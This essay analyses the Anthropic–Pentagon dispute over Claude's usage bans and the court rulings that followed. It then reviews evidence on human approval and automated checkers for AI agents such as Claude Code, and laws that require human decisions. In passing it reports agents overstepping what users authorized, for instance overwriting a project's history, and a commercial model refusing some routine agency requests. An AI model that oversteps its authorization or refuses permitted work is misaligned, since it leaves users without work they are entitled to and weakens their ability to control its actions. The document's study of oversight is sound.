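That changed in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract it uses to buy AI services.

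Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and all other federal agencies. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which he might compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

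The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws.

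### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the law decide how American forces fight, and that an unelected company should not add its own restrictions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

Commanders also need tools that work when they are needed. In upholding one of the designations, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In a minor precedent from 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers also said that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way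 it inspects hardware, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026) for the Associated Press. On this view, the Pentagon has to trust the supplier of each update.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. In an email on January 15, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

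The democratic argument doesn't really answer this point. A manufacturer that declares its product unfit for some use is making a claim about the product's reliability, which doesn't depend on who won an election. But the Pentagon could reply that it tests each model before approving it for operations and can judge reliability for itself. The democratic argument is stronger against the ban on surveillance. Anthropic objected partly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That is an opinion about what the law should forbid, which legislators normally decide.

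A vendor's escape clause can alarm a customer. Michael stated in a court declaration that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that officers would need a company's permission in the middle of an operation, and he cited it as a reason for the designation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

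The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was about who would decide in the future, rather than about a planned weapon. The Pentagon was unwilling to accept a contract that ruled out uses it said it had no plans for, much as governments hesitate to commit firmly to an exchange rate.

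### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26, Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations, and on August 27 ruled against the government. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael called Anthropic hostile in the memo, and two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

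Lin also found that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings outsiders can't inspect. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public. Her final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The ruling therefore protects a company from retaliation but does not require customers to accept the company's limits.

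The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge to the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, and on September 25 it upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words suggest a different kind of threat.

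| Measure against Anthropic | Court's decision | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to all federal agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful | Not in force |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful | Not in force |
| Designation under the law on sabotage of military systems | Lin ruled it unlawful | Not in force |
| Designation under the 2018 purchasing law | D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force |

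The outcomes of both cases could still change. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling. The government had already appealed her March order, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

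### What refusing cost, and what it may have gained

Hegseth named the penalties two days before Anthropic refused, so the company knew what kind of punishment it risked, though not how much money it would lose. The most obvious loss was the agreement worth up to $200 million, but accounts differ on whether it was canceled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, whereas government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

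The threat to other business was much larger. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

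The government did not rebut these figures, but Anthropic prepared them to convince a judge that it faced serious harm. They also apply to a complete blacklist, most of which Lin blocked within a month. By September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News. The contracts whose values appear in Lin's ruling total little more than $200 million, so any higher figure depends on the company's own estimates. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm."

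The September decision may have raised the cost to Anthropic again. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that military contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find that simpler than keeping Claude out of only its military work, so Anthropic can lose sales that the designation doesn't prohibit.

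Anthropic's gains are harder to measure. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the dispute began, but investors had many other reasons to value the company more highly, and Lin's injunction had limited the damage. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The support from rivals' employees suggests that the refusal could help Anthropic recruit, although people can oppose the government's punishment without sharing the company's view of autonomous weapons.

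The refusal may also have made Anthropic easier to believe. Outsiders cannot tell from an announcement alone whether a company would keep a limit under pressure. The refusal gave them some evidence that Anthropic would, but they would have to weigh it against the company's promise to pause, which it gave up in the same week.

The government also kept some ties to Anthropic. In April it discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. A company whose product the government badly wants can more safely refuse its demands than a company that is easy to replace. Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a smaller supplier would do.

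### What other suppliers offered

Huamani reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, so its terms could fit the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic's terms could not, because its ban applied whether or not the use was lawful.

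Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published. He called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so he was not neutral. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, a practical safeguard that doesn't depend on the contract's wording.

Other suppliers apparently raised no objection. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never shared Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth was negotiating and had reason to exaggerate. Still, his January 9 order covered every new AI contract, so any company that wanted one would face the same demand.

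Hegseth's order applied to every competitor at once, as a regulation would, but it discouraged limits by making acceptance of all lawful uses a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. A supplier that kept a stricter limit would lose the Pentagon's business to rivals without one.

### Whether the refusal changed what the military can do

The effect on the military was probably small. Replacing Claude took work, and the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to do it, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. Some weapons can also operate fully autonomously without a language model. According to Fox News, the military has said that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the Iran conflict. If that is true, the restraint comes from the military's own policy, which it can change without asking a supplier.

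The case resembles the two-firm game in which only firm A keeps human approval, except that the customer also punished Anthropic for its promise. If all the leading developers had refused together, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limit, use weaker models or try to force a developer to comply. By itself, Anthropic's refusal mostly determined whose models the Pentagon would use.

Even so, by refusing, Anthropic avoided supplying a tool it considered unsafe for the purpose, and a company may reasonably care about its own part in a harm even if someone else will cause it. The refusal also showed other developers that a company could defy the Pentagon and survive, but it showed them the penalty too. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision would leave American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's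 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision stands, the next supplier will have to expect a larger loss from keeping a similar limit.

### A firm limit with an uncertain end

Anthropic kept its limit under about as much pressure as a customer could apply, which counts against the view that companies always give up their restrictions once these become expensive. But the company had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the talks, so only a narrow core remained. Similarly, in Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank may keep a modest rule even if it would break a stricter one.

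The refusal is much weaker evidence that the ban on autonomous weapons will be permanent, because Amodei's objection would no longer apply once the models became reliable. The company used stronger language in court, arguing that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values." If it meant that this would be true of autonomous weapons however reliable they became, it would need a different argument from the one it gave the Pentagon.

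The published evidence also doesn't describe any test for deciding when Claude had become reliable enough. Anthropic relied on its own training and testing, while the Pentagon and its cloud providers ran their own evaluations. An agreed test with an independent judge would have given both sides a shared standard and made it harder for either to change that standard later. Without one, Anthropic could lift its ban after a favorable internal result, perhaps under pressure from the Pentagon.

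The ban would also have been difficult to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted it. It existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic also could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The company would have learned of a violation only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a whistleblower had reported it.

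## Usage data: what happens to human approval in deployed AI agents

Anthropic has detailed records of how programmers use Claude Code, though it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran most commands or changed files. The records are the best available evidence of what happens to a human approval rule when users want to work faster.

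AI agents already place heavy demands on human attention at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

### From approving to interrupting

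Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

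Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That makes sense for most programming, where users can test the code and undo a bad edit, but it is a poor substitute for approval when an action is irreversible. Users also interrupted mostly for reasons other than danger, most often to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent).

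Growing trust is only one possible reason why experienced users approve less. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may also reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start.

Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to label them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true figures are probably lower.

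### Nearly every request approved

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. By August, they were approving 97 percent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, so they don't accept everything out of habit. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, and judging a design takes a different kind of attention from spotting a dangerous command.

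Users' settings are better evidence that they found the requests tiresome. In the August report, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Claude Code's automated checker, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

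Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other two numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed only what the checker let through, they would have seen 116 dangerous commands and stopped six. But they might have paid closer attention if they had seen fewer requests. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the checker did equally well throughout. Each tester saw just one planted command, so the two refusal rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

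The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a real database. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. Its checker did a little worse on real mistakes. In a March test, it missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 actions in which agents at the company had gone beyond what their users had authorized. Some of those actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so people who are paying attention do catch such mistakes.

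Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated checker. But users chose between the two, and the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work. Mistakes in such work are likely to do more harm under either method.

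Very little of the evidence concerns high-stakes actions. In the earlier study of agent autonomy, only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer.

### From a habit to a default

Anthropic announced the testers' results on August 7. A week later it made the automated checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The checker is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When it blocks one, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

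By late September, the default applied to Claude Code from version 2.1.283 onward, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). That version extended it to subscription plans beyond the original ones. On October 22, Anthropic said that the following week it would make the checker the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

Claude Code users were already clicking through approval requests when Anthropic stopped requiring approval by default. Anthropic had measured how little they noticed and used that measurement as a reason for the change. An organization can produce the same kind of evidence against its own approval rule by giving its reviewers too many requests. The evidence may be accurate, but it doesn't show how well people could review with fewer requests and more time.

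Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the change. It sells the agent's work, and an agent that doesn't wait for its user can work for longer. Among business customers, users of the checker submitted about 25 percent more code changes, although early adopters may be more productive anyway. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for the checker's extra computing, so machine review became free for them, while human review still took their time.

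None of this broke a promise, because approval was a default that users could already switch off and can still switch on. The history of Claude Code is therefore good evidence about what happens to human approval when it is optional. It is weaker evidence about a standing prohibition, because users might be just as impatient with one but couldn't individually opt out.

### Research from outside Anthropic

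Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking hard for reasons to doubt it. A related problem with approval requests predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes research finding that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent forms that looked like familiar boilerplate.

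Independent studies of AI agents have also found that human review is weak. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully read the agent's code and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

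In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm said they approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents also reported being less careful than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and it can't show why these groups differed. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people will review more carefully when more is at stake.

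*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

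People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaches.

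That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the two aren't directly comparable. Yan described each action in plain language, and participants made only 18 decisions. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless enough that approving them was reasonable. For example, 88 percent of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while about 35 percent let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

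"Keep a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight they require, so the policies create a false sense of security. This makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

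### When the person is the weaker check

The test with planted commands suggests that human approval can make an agent less safe. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands, while the checker allowed 116. A rule requiring review by people like these testers instead of the checker would let through nearly eight times as many. A permanent rule would keep the weaker check in place even as the machines improved. Anthropic had already argued in February that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits."

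This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every action. Nobody can properly review hundreds of requests a day, and most are for actions a user could reverse in seconds. Permanently requiring a person to click through them would be like requiring the third crew member in the cockpit, whom airlines had to pay for without any demonstrable gain in safety.

But this argument holds only if an organization has to choose between human and automated review. Claude Code does offer them as alternatives, since its checker reviews actions in place of the user, but Yan tested a design that used both. A model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. People in that group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, not far below the 59.6 percent among people who reviewed all 18. A rule could likewise require an automated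 check on every action and human approval for the few high-stakes ones. Such a rule would make an agent less safe only if the human check led people to neglect the automated one, which is the false security Green warns about.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A rule about who reviews an action works only as well as the reviewer. An organization can instead prohibit an agent from taking certain actions at all. If an agent may delete a hospital's backups once someone clicks "approve," a tired reviewer could let it do so by mistake. A standing prohibition on the agent prevents that mistake, and a person who needs to delete the backups can still do it personally.

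Anthropic kept a limit of this kind when it made the checker the default. The checker is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and organizations can add others. Users who want to take such an action have to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

A flat ban applies even with the user's permission, so the checker also doesn't have to decide whether the user gave it, which is the judgment it had the most trouble with. Anthropic examined the real mistakes that the checker had missed and found that in most cases the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

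In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it. Under "ask" rules, people blocked 66 of the 199 unrequested actions when the assistant sought approval. "Never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

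However, only 16 of the 140 rules were "never," while 114 were "ask." People apparently prefer to decide each time and then say yes, much as Strotz's consumer plans to save next year and then spends. An organization that relies on individual users to forbid dangerous actions should therefore expect few prohibitions.

Flat bans also have technical weaknesses. The "never" rules worked perfectly because Yan had sorted the actions by hand. When an AI model sorted real software tools instead, it missed 14 percent of those that a "never" rule should have stopped. In Claude Code, users can get around the checker's never-approve category by changing modes. Explicit "deny" rules are firmer because they apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. Claude Code also asks in every mode before deleting certain critical folders, but users can turn off this prompt in the mode with the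 fewest checks.

### Keeping a person for the gravest actions

Some high-stakes actions are too useful to ban, and Anthropic still wants people to decide on those. In March it wrote that the checker was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, despite the testers' results, it again advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic had an incentive to praise its checker, so this advice is good evidence that it doesn't consider the checker sufficient for the highest-stakes actions.

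Advice is a weak safeguard, though, because it is optional while the checker is on by default. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who worked on safety-critical systems were also already among the less careful reviewers. Most developers seem to want some protection, since 65 percent said an agent should check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A product could require human approval for those changes and leave routine commands to the machine.

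People would probably pay more attention if they had fewer and weightier decisions to approve, but they might still not judge independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an October 2026 trial in which 50 experts analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. The experts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, and 77 percent repeated its arguments when they explained their choices. Neither option was clearly a mistake, but an agent that recommends a grave action could have a similar influence on the person who has to approve it.

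Senator Slotkin's office wants humans to make decisions on lethal force for the sake of accountability, and evidence that machines catch more errors doesn't address that concern. But a person who approves a strike in seconds, on a machine's recommendation, may take the blame without having made much of a decision.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. A firm that promises human approval for a few grave actions could produce similar evidence by planting dangerous requests among the real ones and publishing how many its reviewers catch. If they catch too few, the firm can send them fewer requests, give them more time or stop the agent from taking those actions.

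## Laws and regulations that require a human decision

Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic could change that on its own. A firm can't drop a legal requirement for a human decision on its own, and its rivals in the same market have to follow the law too. But lawmakers can change the law, and governments compete with each other for investment and military power.

### Why a legislature cannot make a law permanent

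In Britain and the United States, a legislature generally cannot bind its successors. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." If Congress banned AI from ever launching a nuclear weapon and required a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban, a later Congress could still repeal it with an ordinary law.

Britain's experience with early elections shows how little protection such a clause gives. Under an act of 2011, the House of Commons could normally call an early election only if two-thirds of its members voted for one. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed three times to win that many votes. Parliament then passed a short act that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

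Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the doctrine in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that nothing in the text, structure or history of the US Constitution stops Congress from protecting a statute against repeal, and that courts should enforce such protection. The usual objection is that this would let past voters rule present ones. Posner and Vermeule answered that governments already limit their successors' choices when they borrow heavily or go to war. They also saw value in letting lawmakers make promises that others can rely on, which the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example could not do.

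John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport replied in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that a bare majority could use this power to lock in its own policies. They defended entrenchment only where adopting a provision takes the same kind of supermajority as repealing it, as with constitutional amendments.

The disagreement is partly about how well lawmakers can foresee what later voters will need. A Congress that entrenched a broad rule on AI approval in 2026 could easily get it wrong, because it would be guessing about the systems of 2046. A ban on letting a machine start a nuclear war requires much less foresight. The Supreme Court reaffirmed the old doctrine in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), saying that a later Congress remains free to repeal an earlier statute.

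A statute can still be hard to remove. Repeal requires the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and 41 of the 100 senators can normally block a bill. The government can also make it expensive to change a law by signing contracts. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to investors who took over failing savings banks. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. It had the power to do so, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government owed damages.

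### What constitutions and treaties add

Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A limit on AI autonomy in the Constitution would be very hard to remove, but supporters would need the same broad agreement to adopt it. The limit could still be repealed. The national ban on alcohol was added to the Constitution in 1919 and repealed by another amendment in 1933.

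A treaty adds a promise to other countries. American courts will still apply a later act of Congress that conflicts with a treaty, though the United States would then be breaking its international obligations. Governments can also withdraw from treaties. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

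European Union law binds national parliaments more tightly than most treaties do, because it overrides national statutes for as long as the country stays in the EU. Britain could not loosen the EU's rules on automated decisions while it was a member, but after it left, Parliament needed only an ordinary majority to do so.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A French law of 1978 had already barred officials and companies from judging people's behavior solely by an automated profile.

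The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, but the exceptions are wide. An organization may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the result and demand that a human step in. This right to review after the decision is weaker than a requirement that a human approve it beforehand.

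The word "solely" is another weak point, because a company might escape the rule by having an employee click on every result. European judges have tried to prevent this. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Earlier that year, a Dutch appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. Both rulings made the rule stricter without changing its text, so reinterpretation doesn't always favor automation.

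The European Commission proposed a looser text in November 2025. Under the current wording, regulators ask whether an organization needs to automate a decision in order to carry out a contract, and they count it against the organization if a person could reasonably make the decision instead. Under the proposed wording, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. The Commission said this would give companies legal certainty. It presented the wider package as a way to simplify the EU's digital rules and make Europe more competitive, which Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had urged in a 2024 report.

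Britain has gone further. In 2021 a government task force recommended removing Article 22, arguing that it made automating routine work with AI costly and impractical. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept part of the article but reversed the default, so organizations may now generally make serious decisions without a human if they tell the person, let them contest the result and bring in a human on request. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The government expected the whole act to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

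Under the British act, a decision counts as automated only if it had no "meaningful human involvement," and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers. Parliament has to approve these regulations but can't amend them, so a government could change which decisions count as automated without passing a new act. A government has a reason to be careful, because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after the new act had passed, so the risk of losing it has not prevented the loosening in that act.

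### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias. With one exception, the article does not require a person to approve each decision.

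The act makes a special case of AI that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This does require human approval, although lawmakers can waive the double check for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The act doesn't cover military systems.

None of these duties has taken effect yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, along with the other duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were late. It also wanted to reduce companies' costs. Such a delay leaves the text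 of a limit intact, but lawmakers can postpone the limit again, and in the meantime companies build their products without it.

### Health insurers in California

California tightened its rules in the same period. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, AI that insurers use to judge medical necessity "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The software may still approve treatment alone, so the law requires a human only for decisions that could hurt the patient. Texas and Arizona passed similar limits in 2025.

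The law addresses a problem that predates language models. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If the figures are right, a rule that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented this. California's requirement to consider the patient's own case is stronger, but regulators can enforce it only if they check how long doctors spend on each case and what they read.

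Competition was a smaller obstacle here than in the European cases. An insurer can't move its Californian patients to another state, and its rivals in California have to hire doctors too. The state's medical association, which sponsored the bill, also has a professional interest in keeping the rule. But Congress can override state law, and federal law already prevents California from regulating the health plans that many large employers fund themselves.

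### Human judgment in American weapons policy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials have to review most new types before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need.

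The United States has told other governments that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is reasonable, because a ship defending itself against incoming missiles has no time to wait for approval. But it also means a commander might meet the standard just by deciding to switch on a weapon. The Pentagon wrote the standard, interprets it and can rewrite it. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive, citing the pace of AI progress.

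The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to move part of this power to Congress. Its draft of the 2027 defense act, finished on June 10, would put the "appropriate levels" standard into law. According to Liang, the committee tried to define the standard by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also keep records of how the weapon chose its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

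These are requirements for supervision, and a weapon could meet them all while choosing and striking targets without human approval. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Some of the protection also depends on funding, and the office that would test whether the weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

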